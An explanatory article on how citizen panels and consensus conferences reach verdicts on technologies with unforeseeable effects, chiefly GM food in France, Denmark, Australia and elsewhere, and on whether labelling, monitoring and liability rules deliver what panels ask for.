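# How citizen panels judge technologies whose outcomes cannot be foreseen: conditional approval, monitoring and moratoria

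## How do citizen panels reach a verdict on a new technology?

In September 2022, 21 people with personal experience of genetic disease met near Cambridge for four days to discuss whether the British government should ever consider legalising the editing of human embryos for serious genetic conditions. Seventeen said yes and four said no, and the group made 15 recommendations about what had to be in place first, according to Wellcome Connecting Science's *Report of the UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo Editing* (2022).

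A lay panel is a group of citizens without special knowledge of a subject, chosen to study a question and report on it. Since the 1970s, parliaments, ministries, universities and charities have convened such panels, many of them on technologies whose effects nobody could predict, from genetically modified (GM) crops to the burial of nuclear waste. The members hear experts, argue among themselves and answer a set question, known as the charge. Their answers are advisory and tend to be longer than a yes or a no. Marris and Joly (1999) observed in *Between Consensus and Citizens* that the typical outcome, in France in 1998 as elsewhere, is an account of the conditions under which a technology should go ahead.

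### The consensus conference, step by step

The consensus conference is the format designed specifically for technology, and it began as a meeting of experts. In 1976 the United States Congress became alarmed by rising health-care costs, and the National Institutes of Health responded with conferences at which specialists spent three or four days assessing one medical technology, such as magnetic resonance imaging. Wallace (2001), in *The issue of framing and consensus conferences*, traces the Danish version to that model. The Danish Board of Technology, which parliament had set up in 1986 to advise it and to stir public debate, replaced the specialists on the panel with ordinary citizens and called specialists as witnesses. The first such conference, in 1987, dealt with gene technology in industry and agriculture. By the end of 1999 Denmark had held 18 and other countries at least 19, and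 Marris and Joly note that 12 of those 19 concerned genetics.

Work starts long before the citizens arrive. Heierbacher writes in *The Danish Board of Technology* that around 2002 the Board gathered well over 100 topic suggestions a year, had its staff research 20 of them and took on six or seven. It typically held one or two consensus conferences a year. An advisory committee oversees each conference. According to *Lay Citizen Deliberations* (Hendriks 2005), its many duties include the selection of the citizens, the briefing material and the list of possible witnesses. The committee usually includes academics, people who run public consultations and the least partial experts the organisers can find, and sometimes interest groups.

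Organisers have recruited panels in two ways. The Context Institute describes how the Board advertised in newspapers and volunteers wrote letters about their backgrounds and their reasons for wanting to take part. The Co-Intelligence Institute describes how the Board invited about 1,000 randomly selected adults and picked 14 from those who were willing. With both methods, organisers look for a demographic spread and avoid people with a professional stake in the subject. Australia's first panel, which considered gene technology in food in 1999, had 14 members, including an artist, a stockbroker, an engineer, a tarot reader and a furniture maker. Both methods select only people who want to take part, and a panel of 14 or 15 can reflect a country's variety but isn't a reliable sample of its opinions.

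The panel then meets for two preparatory weekends. Members learn the basics of the subject and get used to working together. By the end of the second weekend, they have written their questions for the conference and chosen experts to answer them from a list that the organisers supply. The experts they choose can still give one-sided advice. At a British conference on radioactive waste in 1999, the panel tried to avoid pro- and anti-nuclear groups and asked for independent consultants instead. The three who took its questions on the future of nuclear power all favoured it, which frustrated the panel. This account comes from Wallace, who was a scientist at Greenpeace UK and so was not neutral in the dispute.

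The conference usually lasts three or four days, often in a parliament building, with an audience of 50 to 100. For the first two days, the experts answer the panel's questions in public. Between sessions, the panel members withdraw to clear up misunderstandings and draft further questions. A facilitator, who should not be an expert in the subject, helps the panel work together. The facilitator also keeps the experts to the panel's questions, although some conferences give this job to a separate chair.

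The panel then withdraws to write, which Marris and Joly say takes about 24 hours, including a night. Panels normally don't vote. According to *The Danish Consensus Conference* (2026), a critical evaluation of the format, agreement has to emerge from discussion rather than from a majority or a bargain. Organisers have applied this rule unevenly, and Wallace found it stricter in Britain than in Denmark. In *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience* (2012), Stirling objects to the aim of consensus itself. He argues that requiring consensus can close down a political disagreement just as a narrow expert assessment can, and he would rather have citizens map the different paths a technology might take and what each would imply.

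On the last day the panel presents its report to politicians, experts and the press. At some conferences the experts may reply, and the panel can then revise its text. The report then goes to parliament as advice, which is easy to ignore. A study that Heierbacher cites found that three quarters of Danish members of parliament knew of consensus conferences, but only 13% of those who did thought the conferences sometimes led to debates or initiatives in parliament. Some panels have influenced policy, however. Denmark banned employers from requiring blood tests for job applicants in 1992, partly because a panel had firmly opposed them.

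### Citizens' juries and deliberative polls

Two other recurring formats differ from the consensus conference mainly in size and in how they turn members' separate views into a result. The averages below come from Česnulaitytė's 2020 comparison of 289 public deliberations in *Models of representative deliberative processes*, a chapter for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

| Format | Average size | Average length | How it ends | Output |
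|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus conference | 16 people | 4.0 days | Agreement through discussion | A report the panel writes together |
| Citizens' jury | 34 people | 4.1 days | Often a vote | Recommendations, often with a count of votes |
| Deliberative poll | 226 people | 1.6 days | A second survey | Figures for opinion before and after |

(Hendriks arrives at eight days for the consensus conference because she counts both preparatory weekends.)

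Ned Crosby devised the citizens' jury in the United States in 1971 while writing a doctoral thesis on social ethics. His version had 12 to 24 members who met for three to six days in a row. The jury on embryo editing was close to that pattern, except that its organisers wanted patients rather than a cross-section of the public, which was a large departure. They received 101 expressions of interest, kept 95 and used a random number generator to fill quotas that favoured women, people of reproductive age, members of ethnic minorities and people who had considered genetic testing of embryos. Its 17 to 4 vote is therefore evidence about informed people with a stake in the matter, and a jury of the general public might have voted differently.

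A vote has the advantage of recording disagreement. Some members of the embryo jury were so troubled by the inequalities disabled people already face that they could not support the technology for now, and the count shows that they were outvoted rather than persuaded. Such splits are less common than one might expect. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) cites research on citizens' panels in which three quarters of the proposed policies had the support of more than 90% of members. It also mentions that panels often pass on only the recommendations that reach a 75% threshold, which would make the published recommendations look more harmonious than the discussion behind them.

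A deliberative poll measures how its members' opinions change, without asking them to write anything together. James Fishkin, now at Stanford, came up with the idea in 1988. According to Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, researchers survey a random sample of the population, send its members balanced briefing papers and bring them together for a weekend. The members talk in small groups with trained moderators and question competing experts and politicians, then answer the original survey again. In a 2011 South Korean poll on unification with the North, for instance, the share who thought South Korea should possess nuclear weapons fell from 53% to 34%.

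The larger sample makes the numbers a more reliable guide to what an informed public would think. But members can answer only the questions the organisers ask, so the result cannot include a condition that nobody put in the questionnaire. This format suits some decisions well. In 2017 the South Korean government asked 471 citizens whether to resume building two nuclear reactors; they recommended resuming, and the government did. A panel that writes its own report can attach conditions to its approval, and most verdicts on new technologies come from panels of that kind.

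### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

*Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), the European Environment Agency's study of twentieth-century hazards, separates three situations that call for different responses, although people often use "uncertainty" for any gap in knowledge about a technology's effects.

Under risk, people know what can happen and how likely it is. Asbestos has been a risk in this sense since 1965: inhaling the dust causes lung disease and cancer at known rates, and the response is to keep people away from it. Under uncertainty, people know what can happen but not how likely it is. Antibiotics in animal feed may breed resistance that spreads to human medicine, and from 1969 regulators knew of that danger but could not estimate its probability. Under ignorance, people do not know what can happen. Before 1974, nobody had foreseen that CFCs, gases common in refrigerators and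 spray cans, would damage the ozone layer. A substance can also move from one category to another. Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, was an unforeseen effect of asbestos before 1959 and a known risk a few years later.

Stirling adds a further difficulty, ambiguity, where people disagree about what counts as harm. Much of the dispute over GM crops involves ambiguity. One person worries about toxicity and another about the livelihoods of small farmers, so better estimates of probability would not resolve their disagreement.

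Under risk, a panel could in principle multiply the size of each possible harm by its probability, add up the results and weigh the total against the benefits. Under uncertainty, the panel does not know the probabilities, but it can still consider whether the worst harm on its list would be acceptable. Under ignorance, the list is incomplete, and no witness can complete it. Approving the technology outright then means assuming that nothing serious is missing. Rejecting it outright means assuming the opposite, and the agency warns that excessive precaution leads to lost innovations and abandoned lines of research. A panel also cannot count on correcting a mistaken approval later. Stirling points to the QWERTY keyboard and the light-water reactor as choices that became hard to reverse once industries had organised around them.

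A panel can still make recommendations when nobody can foresee what a technology will do. The agency recommends long-term monitoring, and it suggests treating general properties of a chemical, such as persistence in the environment or build-up in living things, as warning signs even when nobody can name the harm they might lead to. Requirements like these are hard to express in a yes-or-no verdict.

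Gaps in the science do not seem to explain every condition, though. The organisers of the embryo jury wanted the discussion to focus on ethics and society, so they told members to assume that editing would one day hit its target 100% of the time, without unintended changes to other DNA. The jury still made 15 recommendations, on matters such as consent, insurance and equal access to treatment.

### Four kinds of verdict

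Panel verdicts fall into four kinds.

- Approval: the technology may go ahead, and the panel asks for nothing beyond the rules that already exist.
- Conditional approval: the technology may go ahead provided that stated requirements are met.
- Moratorium: a temporary halt, ended by a date, by a stated condition or by a new decision. Whatever has to happen for the halt to end is its release condition.
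- Refusal: the technology should not go ahead, and the panel names nothing that would change its mind.

The embryo jury's verdict counts as conditional approval, although the 17 jurors in the majority agreed only that there were some circumstances in which a government should *consider* changing the law. The jurors had been asked whether any such circumstances existed, and that wording made a conditional answer likely.

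Requirements come in two sorts, and the difference between them matters more than what a panel calls its verdict. One sort is the prior condition, which somebody must meet before the technology goes ahead. For example, the embryo jury wanted people with edited genomes to have the same access to insurance as everyone else. A panel could make that a prior condition by approving the technology once the law guarantees equal access. Another panel might call for a moratorium until the law does so. Both verdicts would allow the technology to go ahead once the guarantee is in place, and both would amount to a refusal if it never is. They differ only if the moratorium ends with a new decision, because the technology could then still be refused after the law guarantees equal access.

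The two verdicts do differ in tone and in who has to act. "Yes, once" reads as support, while "no, until" reads as opposition. The first leaves the work to the people who want the technology, who have a strong incentive to meet the condition and perhaps to announce too early that they have met it. The second needs an authority to impose the halt and, later, to declare the release condition met. How much this matters in practice depends on existing law. Britain already forbids starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, so a prior condition there holds by default and nobody has to enforce it. If a product is already in the shops, a prior condition has no effect until someone takes the product off sale.

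A continuing condition lets the technology start and applies for as long as it is in use. Monitoring is the usual example. Some demands are both preconditions and continuing conditions. Labelling, for example, needs a law before the first sale and a label on every packet after that. In November 1997 the French government announced requirements of both kinds. It would authorise no further GM plants other than maize until studies had shown that they posed no risk to the environment and a public debate had finished. Meanwhile it would let farmers grow one variety of GM maize, and a new expert committee would monitor the effects on health and the environment.

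The hold on the other plants gave protection without anyone having to watch for harm, while protection from the maize depended on the committee noticing any harm and on somebody then being willing and able to act. But a condition that must be met before release can address only worries that somebody already has. A panel in 1960 could have required any number of safety tests before approving CFCs, but it would not have known to ask about the ozone layer. Monitoring might have caught the damage, though only after the gases were in the air.

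## What did panels decide about genetically modified food?

Up to 1999, organisers of consensus conferences chose GM food and farming more often than any other subject. Marris and Joly list 19 conferences held outside Denmark, ten of which dealt with GM organisms in food and agriculture. Denmark held its first conference, on gene technology, in 1987 and one on GM food in 1999. The panels were similar in size and followed much the same procedure, so their verdicts are easier to compare than most.

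When the first conference met in 1987, most of the commercial decisions about gene technology had not yet been made. In 1996 farmers, mainly in the United States, grew GM soya, maize and cotton on a large scale for the first time, and the harvest reached countries that had hardly discussed GM crops. Eight countries held their first conference on GM food between 1996 and 1999, so most of the GM panels were judging products that companies had already developed and were often already selling. Marris and Joly think these governments wanted a way to end a dispute that their usual procedures had failed to settle, more than an early debate about the future of farming. Swiss and Austrian organisers found the subject too difficult for a first attempt and began with electricity and ozone pollution instead.

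### France, 1998

The French conference was the public debate the government had promised in November 1997, when it approved one GM maize for growing. A parliamentary office ran it under Jean-Yves Le Déaut, a Socialist member of parliament. He had about six months to organise it, half the time Danish organisers consider necessary. The government set this schedule because it feared that the United States, which wanted to sell its GM crops in Europe, would not wait beyond July 1998.

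The organisers worried that interest groups would manipulate the result, so they kept those groups off the steering committee of seven researchers and had a marketing agency recruit the citizens instead of advertising in newspapers. Several environmental groups refused to take part. One of their complaints was that the government had announced the debate and the maize authorisation together, so the debate could only serve to make the authorisation acceptable.

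Panel members had the same suspicion. *À la recherche d’une « démocratie technique »* (Joly, Marris and Hermitte, 2003) analyses video recordings of the preparatory weekends. Hermitte had also sat on the steering committee. One member asked what was left for the panel to do now that the maize had been approved. Another wondered whether the government would use the panel as an excuse if something went wrong. Members also doubted that they knew enough to advise anyone. They stopped trying to become minor experts and instead made the real experts argue with each other, by limiting opening statements to five minutes and returning repeatedly to points on which the witnesses disagreed.

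Over a day and a half in June 1998, 27 experts appeared before the panel, among them representatives of Monsanto, Novartis, Nestlé and Danone. The 14 citizens then spent 20 hours behind closed doors, night included, and presented their report on 22 June. Many observers summed it up as "yes, but". The panel did not oppose GM organisms as such, and it made six main requests:

- clear and reliable labelling, with GM and non-GM products kept separate and traceable through the whole food chain;
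- a place for representatives of society in the regulatory system;
- new laws to settle who is liable if harm comes to light later;
- more public research on ecological risks;
- more state funding for public research in general;
- no antibiotic marker genes in GM plants. (Developers insert these resistance genes to identify the cells that have taken up new DNA, and critics feared that disease-causing bacteria might acquire them.)

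Most of this, except the request about liability, was already in the government's announcement of November 1997 or in the public debate around it. According to Joly and colleagues, the members reacted strongly when they realised how hard it would be to pursue anyone for damage. The liability request is also the one best suited to unforeseen outcomes, since a liability law can apply to a harm that nobody has thought of yet. The request about marker genes also differed from the others, because in it the members rejected outright one way of making a GM plant.

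Panel members brought up a total moratorium several times but could not all agree on it, so the report stated that, until the conditions were satisfied, "part of the panel believes that a moratorium would be advisable". Those members wanted the conditions met first, whereas the others were apparently willing to let GM crops go ahead while the government worked to meet the conditions. It would also have been hard to say when such a moratorium should end, because although a government can show that it has passed a liability law, "greater" research funding has no obvious finishing point.

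Marris and Joly consider the clause unusual for a consensus conference. They suspect that the witnesses encouraged it, because several scientists, the Green party, campaign groups and a farmers' union had urged the panel to call for a moratorium. Industry representatives seemed relieved that the panel had gone no further.

Opponents of GM crops then often quoted only half of the sentence. They left out the opening words, which tied the moratorium to the conditions, so a halt that the government could have ended by acting seemed to have no stated end. In 2002, after a round of expert hearings on field trials, Inf'OGM, a French group that monitors GM crops, gave a different version. It reported that members of the 1998 panel had pointed out how much they had already said at the time, including that a moratorium was advisable because so little was known about the crops' effects. On that account,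 the halt would depend on whether enough was known, which is much harder to establish than whether a law has been passed.

### What the French government did next

Le Déaut delivered his own report on 30 June, eight days after the panel's. He supported most of the panel's requests but disagreed on two points. He wanted to ban only one type of antibiotic marker gene and to judge the other type case by case. He also wanted any citizens' commission to be separate from the expert committee that assessed GM plants, while the panel had asked for two sub-committees within that committee.

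The French government announced its policy on 30 July. It approved two more lines of GM maize and imposed a two-year moratorium on plants such as oilseed rape, which can cross with other species. It promised labelling and a national system for tracing GM plants. It declined to ban marker genes, arguing that antibiotic use in medicine and animal feed did far more to spread resistance. The moratorium differed from the one that part of the panel had wanted, because it covered only some plants and would end after two years whether or not anyone had met the panel's conditions.

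The panel's influence on any of this is hard to judge, because the government never replied to its report. Participedia, an online database of public participation, concludes that the recommendations apparently had little effect on policy. Marris and Joly give the panel more credit. They found the July policy essentially the same as that of November 1997, but officials told them that the panel had strengthened the government's position, and some parts of the government had not accepted the earlier policy. Joly and colleagues add that the conference overcame resistance to labelling among farmers and food companies, some of whom had not taken the idea seriously.

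By the end of 1999 the results were mixed. The government had found substantial new money for research on the effects of GM crops, including effects that regulators had previously dismissed as irrelevant. Traceability had not got beyond feasibility studies, and there had been no major reform of the expert committee to include the public. France had joined four other governments in pressing for a halt to new authorisations in the European Union. Very few GM crops were growing in France by then, but this was mainly because the highest administrative court had suspended the authorisation to grow the first GM maize in September 1998. Farmers sowed only 74 hectares of GM maize the following year.

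The "yes" was also less lasting than the government might have hoped. In 2001 the French food safety agency found traces of GM material in a significant share of conventional maize seed. David Byrne, the European commissioner for consumer protection, responded that such traces were unavoidable and people would have to put up with them. Joly and colleagues point out that the panel had accepted further exploration of GM crops only if consumers had a real choice. They argue that once this condition seemed likely to fail, it was no surprise that some people came to see destroying field trials as legitimate. A government cannot fairly claim a panel's support if it neglects the conditions the panel attached to its approval.

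### Panels in other countries

The Danish panel of 1987 advised flatly against government funding for genetic modification. The Open University's *Consensus conference on plant biotechnology*, part of a course on public dialogue, describes how a panel on food irradiation gave the same advice about that technology, and how parliament agreed with both. Parliament then left animal gene technology out of a research programme. The advice concerned public money, and whether companies should be free to develop the technology themselves is a separate question.

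Britain's first conference, in November 1994, had 16 members chosen from more than 400 applicants. They included a road sweeper, an airline pilot and a retired engineer, according to the Open University's *Consensus conferences*. Campaign groups had accused the organisers of belonging to the GM lobby, so the panel sent the steering committee and even its own facilitator out of the room while it wrote its report. The eight-page report, described in Times Higher Education's *A bridge over muddled waters* (1994), gave short answers to seven questions the panel had set, including questions about the impact on consumers, moral problems and the prospects for effective regulation. It made several policy recommendations, but the Open University calls such statements "rather bland" because a panel that has to agree is unlikely to support anything radical. The head of the research council that had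 paid for the conference promised to take the findings into account, but they had negligible influence on policy.

Hendriks notes that Australia, Denmark and Canada all held conferences on genetically modified (GM) food in March 1999. Renouf (1999) summarised the Australian panel's 12 main recommendations in an e-mail on 13 March. In the fourth and most forceful, the panel called for no new commercial releases of GM food, and no unlabelled imports, until Australia had a new gene technology authority, a clear position on the Biosafety Protocol (a planned treaty on trade in GM organisms) and a comprehensive labelling system in operation.

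This is a moratorium with conditions for lifting it, though it could also be read as conditional approval. Anyone could have checked fairly easily whether the three requirements had been met, which was not true of every French request. The panel asked for institutions that would make later decisions properly, with public deliberations and fines large enough to matter to a company, but did not require proof that GM food was safe.

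The Australians also asked for ongoing conditions, such as a register of adverse reactions. They wanted all GM foods labelled and rejected "substantial equivalence", under which regulators treat a GM food as ordinary if it is sufficiently similar to the conventional version. The labelling that the French government had promised in 1997 exempted foods on this ground. Two panels that both ask for labelling may therefore want quite different rules.

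The Danish panel had 14 members and met from 12 to 15 March. Participedia records that it opposed a complete ban and favoured very strict regulation, with risk assessment and effective controls for both trials and production. It also wanted full information for consumers, rules to prevent monopolies, and good access to GM plants for developing countries. It called for more public research money to make the authorities as competent as the manufacturers they supervised. The members saw few or no direct advantages in the GM foods of the day but thought some might emerge in the long term, so their conditional approval mainly kept the option open.

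A Danish citizens' jury on GM plants reached a similar but more favourable conclusion. According to Participedia, the jurors thought growing the plants would benefit Denmark, provided that the authorities controlled them strictly, carefully examined their effect on groundwater and required labels. The jurors also wanted plants for industrial use to cause no more pollution than traditional production.

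The French, Australian and 1999 Danish panels worried about the power of companies as well as about safety, so toxicological evidence alone could not have met their demands. The French members warned that multinationals could leave farmers financially dependent on them. The Danes wanted protection against monopolies, and the Australians asked the national competition authority to hold an inquiry into multinationals in the food industry.

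New Zealand's verdict is the hardest to determine. A panel there first considered plant biotechnology in August 1996. PeaceLink's *Ultimo resoconto e deliberazioni dai Forum "Talking Technology"* explains that organisers brought it back for a single day on 8 May 1999 because the debate had become much more prominent. Fourteen members heard seven speakers on labelling and safety. The environmental website ecoglobe, in its report *Lay Forum on Genetically Engineered Foods* (1999), described their findings in its own words as "a vote of no confidence" in the country's food safety precautions. Two days later, an editor's note in ecoglobe's *Draft conclusions of the Lay Panel of 8 May 1999* (1999) said the panel had complained of having only "90 seconds" to write its conclusions, and so had largely copied the more positive ones from 1996. The draft conclusions are therefore poor evidence of what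 the members thought in 1999, and the website's summary is not much better.

Norway also returned to the subject after its 1996 conference on GM food. Bioteknologinemnda (2000), the country's biotechnology advisory board, announced a follow-up for autumn 2000 with the national technology board and three research ethics committees.

| Country and year | Panel size | Verdict | Main conditions or requests |
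|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark 1987 | – | No government funding | – |
| United Kingdom 1994 | 16 | Separate answers to seven questions | Several policy recommendations |
| New Zealand 1996 and 1999 | 14 (in 1999) | Positive in 1996, unclear in 1999 | Labelling and food safety were the topics in 1999 |
| France 1998 | 14 | Conditional approval; some members wanted a moratorium until the conditions were met | Labelling and traceability, citizens in regulation, liability law, public research, no antibiotic marker genes |
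| Denmark 1999 | 14 | Conditional approval | Strict risk assessment and control, consumer information, rules against monopolies, competent authorities |
| Australia 1999 | 14 | Moratorium on new releases and unlabelled imports | New authority, position on the Biosafety Protocol, full labelling |

### Is a list of conditions the typical outcome?

Marris and Joly argue that anyone who had looked at earlier conferences would have expected the French one to produce a list of conditions, mostly about the institutions around a technology and not about particular products. Before it took place, almost everyone involved instead expected a clear verdict for or against GM organisms, which industry feared and campaigners hoped for.

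France, Denmark in 1999 and Australia clearly fit this description. The French report contains a small exception, because its request to do without marker genes was a ruling on a technique. Britain fits half of it. Its panel answered seven questions separately and gave no for-or-against verdict, but its bland policy recommendations were not quite a set of conditions. Denmark in 1987 fits badly, because its panel recommended simply withholding the money. New Zealand is too unclear to count.

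Three or four cases can't establish what is typical. Suppose that one panel in three gave a plain yes or no. Four panels in a row would still avoid doing so about one time in five, by luck alone. And this calculation assumes that the panels were independent of one another, which they were not. They used versions of the same Danish procedure, they considered many of the same crops, and the Australian and Danish panels met in the same month. (Direct copying is unlikely in the French case at least, because the organisers deliberately avoided reading other panels' reports.)

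Marris and Joly's list of ten GM conferences can't confirm the generalisation, because it gives the subject of each conference but not its verdict. Six of the ten are not in the count above: those in Norway, South Korea, Canada and Switzerland, a Dutch one on GM animals and a second New Zealand one on biotechnological pest control. If most of those panels had voted for or against, the generalisation would fail. Marris and Joly knew the field well, so their view deserves some weight, even though it is a judgement rather than a count of verdicts.

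Studies that compare countries have mostly examined how the panel format works rather than what panels decided. Einsiedel, Jelsøe and Breck (2001), in *Publics at the technology table*, compared the three conferences of March 1999 and concluded that the format "travels well" beyond northern Europe. Dryzek and Tucker, in *Deliberative innovation to different effect*, compared GM food conferences in Denmark, France and the United States and found that what such panels can achieve depends heavily on the political system. Nielsen, Lassen and Sandøe (2007), in *Democracy at its best*, also evaluated panels across countries, with models of democracy as one theme. The format can work well in several countries even if their panels reach different verdicts, and similar reports can lead to very different results.

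Consensus conferences may also understate outright opposition. One woman left the French panel partway through, when she understood that genetic modification moves genes between species and even between kingdoms of life. She therefore had no vote on the final report. The organisers had selected her because she seemed to have no stake in the subject. Joly and colleagues conclude that the method excludes part of the radical opposition, since only people willing to debate a technology can take part. A few citizens' juries elsewhere did refuse GM crops outright.

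The questions a panel works on also affect what it recommends. One question for the New Zealand panel, reproduced in ecoglobe's *Report of the Lay Panel of 8 May 1999* (1999), was how to ensure that the country developed appropriate regulations. Even a panellist who would rather not have the technology at all would answer that by recommending regulations. Joly and colleagues see a similar limit in France, where the panel had little time or opportunity to explore alternatives and mostly set conditions for a technique it took as given.

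Marris and Joly's claim that calls for a moratorium are unusual looks weaker than their claim about conditions. Of the three panels that best fit their description, Australia's recommended a halt and part of France's wanted one. Both halts came with conditions for ending them, so they are compatible with the general pattern. But Australia's halt would have made a company with a new GM food wait until the government had done three things, whereas under Denmark's strict regulation the company could have applied for approval at once.

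## Do labelling, monitoring and liability rules do what panels want from them?

The strict regulation that the Danish panel of 1999 preferred depends on rules that keep working after a crop reaches the market. Panels ask mainly for three kinds of rules: labels, monitoring, and laws on who pays if something goes wrong. Each works only if several people do their part in sequence. The European Union has more than 20 years of experience with all three.

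### Labelling

People usually want labels so that shoppers can avoid a product, but labels also help to trace it. If a new variety of GM soya caused a rare allergy and nearly everyone had eaten it in unlabelled mixtures, doctors would have few unexposed people to compare with their patients, and an authority that wanted to recall the soya would not know which packets contained it. Labels and the records behind them help with both problems whatever the harm is, so they suit harms that nobody has foreseen.

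A GM label is meaningful only if the law defines what counts as GM. Growers, shippers and manufacturers then have to keep GM produce separate and tell their buyers which is which, and somebody has to check that they do. Shops also have to stock both kinds so that shoppers have a choice.

*Swings and roundabouts* (Marris 2000) reports that the EU's first GM labelling rules, which took effect in May 1997, did not cover the GM soya and maize that regulators had already authorised. Those crops supplied most of the GM ingredients on the market, and the EU took another year to include them. Tracing also failed in France. Farmers there harvested about 20,000 tonnes of GM maize in 1998, the year a court suspended the authorisation to grow it. The government claimed to have stored the harvest, but according to Marris nobody quite knew what had happened to it, and some probably went into animal feed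 and starch.

*Precautionary Expertise for GM Crops (PEG)* (Levidow, 2003) explains that several governments then made full labelling and traceability a condition for ending a halt on new GM crops. The EU adopted such rules in 2003. Every firm that handles a GM product must tell the next firm in writing that it is GM and keep the record for five years. Food made from a GM crop needs a label even if processing has removed all the altered DNA, as with refined oil, so inspectors have to rely on paperwork where a laboratory test would find nothing. The rules exempt accidental traces of up to 0.9% of an ingredient. They also require no label on meat, milk or eggs from animals that ate GM feed, which is a large gap because GM soya and maize were widely used as feed.

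French officials thought labelling was compatible with approving GM food, while the industry and the American authorities thought strict labelling worked against it. Carrefour and other large retailers began removing GM ingredients from their own brands as early as 1998, before the 2003 rules. As a result, shoppers could mostly avoid GM food, but those willing to buy it found little on sale. Marris attributes the retailers' decision to confusion in public policy, so the labels may have had little to do with this limited choice.

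### Monitoring for a harm that somebody has named

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) requires any company that wants to market a GM organism in the EU to submit a monitoring plan with its application. It also limits each consent to ten years, after which the company must apply for renewal. The plan aims to confirm what the risk assessment assumed about the harms it identified, which regulators call case-specific monitoring, and to find harms the assessment missed, which they call general surveillance.

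Case-specific monitoring applies, for example, to MON 810, an insect-resistant maize grown in Spain and Portugal. The plant makes a protein that kills corn borers, caterpillars that tunnel through maize stems. It is called Bt maize because the gene for the protein comes from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*. The named harm is that corn borers might evolve resistance. To slow this down, farmers must plant a refuge, a patch of ordinary maize where susceptible insects survive. When a rare resistant insect mates with one of them, the offspring inherit only one copy of the resistance gene and, if the plan works, still die on the Bt maize.

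Monitoring needs a baseline, here the susceptibility of corn borers before farmers grew the crop. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 3 October 2002 establishing guidance notes supplementing Annex VII* (2002) advises companies to establish this baseline before they start looking for effects, or to compare GM fields with similar fields without GM crops. Monitoring also needs an indicator, such as the share of larvae that survive a dose of the toxin, and a detection threshold, the smallest change that the sampling can reliably detect. Finally, someone must be required to do the monitoring, and someone must have the power to stop farmers from growing the crop.

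Experts at the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) recommend that monitoring of Bt corn be able to detect resistance once 3% of the gene copies in the insect population are resistant, while there is still time to act. Monitoring in the 2017 season was not sensitive enough to do this, according to EFSA's assessment, as reported in Genetic Literacy Project's *GMO Bt corn cultivation in EU poses no threat* (2019).

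Resistance is hard to detect while it is rare. Suppose an insect survives on the maize only if it has two resistant copies of a gene. If 3% of copies are resistant and insects mate at random, about 9 in 10,000 insects (0.03 × 0.03) have two. Researchers who expose larvae to the toxin would need to test about 3,300 to have a 95% chance of finding even one survivor. With a genetic test that recognised every resistant copy, they would need only about 50 insects for the same chance of finding a resistant copy, but they would first have to know which genes to look for.

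The same assessment found no sign of harm to health or the environment. This is evidence against large harms, but monitoring that cannot detect early resistance would find none even if it were there.

Spanish farmers' compliance with the refuge rule was another weak point. Álvarez, Camargo and colleagues, in *Assessment of the 2020 post-market environmental monitoring report*, found full compliance in Portugal but partial compliance in Spain, although corn borers collected in north-eastern Spain that year showed no symptoms of resistance. Messéan, Álvarez and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of the 2021 post-market environmental monitoring report*, again found partial compliance in Spain. By 2022 compliance was high in both countries, though some doubt remained about areas where farms growing the maize are clustered.

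The company that sells the seed must monitor it. The company designs the plan, pays for the work and compiles the results. National authorities may carry out their own monitoring, but the Council's guidance states that this does not replace the company's. Inf'OGM complains in *In Spain, are some insects beginning to resist GM maize* that Monsanto, and then Bayer, which bought it, have only partly made the improvements to MON 810 monitoring that European experts have called for since 2010. Inf'OGM is a critic of the industry, but EFSA's remark about sensitivity supports the complaint.

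Authorities can change the plan, and they can suspend or withdraw a consent. The ten-year limit should give them a regular occasion to use these powers, since a company that had ignored requests for better data would risk losing its renewal. MON 810 never really faced such a review. Monsanto applied for renewal in 2007, but the EU's governments could not agree on GM crops, and under EU law an authorisation stays valid until a decision is made on its renewal. The delay favoured Monsanto, since farmers went on growing the maize under the 1998 consent for well over a decade afterwards.

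### Surveillance for harms nobody has thought of

General surveillance comes closest to what a panel worried about unforeseen effects wants, but it is much weaker. The Council's guidance describes it as largely routine observation, a "look - see" approach, and says that unforeseen effects are very difficult if not impossible to predict. The *GA21xT25 environmental monitoring plan*, which covers a GM maize that companies may import but not grow in the EU, says that general surveillance "is not based on a particular hypothesis".

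Without a hypothesis, researchers do not know which baseline to record, so the right measurement may not exist when a change begins, and they cannot calculate how many samples are enough. Tracking more indicators only partly helps, because some will change by chance. If researchers test 100 indicators once a year and treat any result with a probability of 1 in 20 or less of arising by chance as an alarm, they can expect five false alarms a year. With a stricter limit of 1 in 2,000, they would expect one false alarm in 20 years, but they would also miss many small real changes.

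A real change also has to be explained. Bird numbers near GM fields might fall because of the crop, a new pesticide or a wet spring. Under the directive, companies are to consider such alternatives before blaming the crop, which is fair but takes time. Delayed and indirect effects are the hardest to attribute, because much else will have changed by the time they appear.

Which problems monitoring finds depends largely on who does it. The annual reports for MON 810 draw on questionnaires to farmers, who are well placed to notice odd weeds or a failing crop but not a change in soil microbes or an illness in a distant city. The Council's guidance also suggests that seed companies could send representatives or consultants to watch for problems as part of the service they sell with the seed. This is cheap because these people already visit the fields, but their employer has an interest in what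 they find.

However, surveillance without a specific hypothesis can succeed when someone has kept good records for a long time. British scientists discovered the ozone hole in 1985 because they had been measuring ozone over Antarctica since the 1950s. Chemists already suspected that CFCs destroyed ozone, but nobody had predicted such a large loss there. The guidance similarly allows companies to use existing programmes, such as wildlife surveys and veterinary records. A panel that wants protection from surprises might therefore do better to ask for public, long-running measurements than for another plan from the company.

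France, by contrast, put outsiders in charge of monitoring. In February 1998 it set up the "biovigilance" committee it had promised the year before. Half of the members were not scientists, and they included Greenpeace, a consumer organisation and the Confédération paysanne, a farmers' union that opposed GM crops. These groups had good reason to look hard for problems, but farmers planted only about 1,600 hectares of GM maize in 1998 and hardly any after that, so the committee's work was, in Marris's words, "very limited". Its record therefore can't show whether independent monitors would have done better than the company that monitored the crops grown in Spain.

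### Liability

A liability law makes whoever caused a harm pay for it, without having to list the possible harms in advance. A company that expects to pay for any damage also has a reason to look for dangers that regulators have missed.

To get compensation, a victim has to notice the damage, identify the product and prove that it caused the damage. The law must then hold the company responsible, and the company must still exist and have enough money to pay. Labelling matters for compensation too, because a farmer with a contaminated harvest or a patient with a new allergy can't sue anyone without knowing where the product came from.

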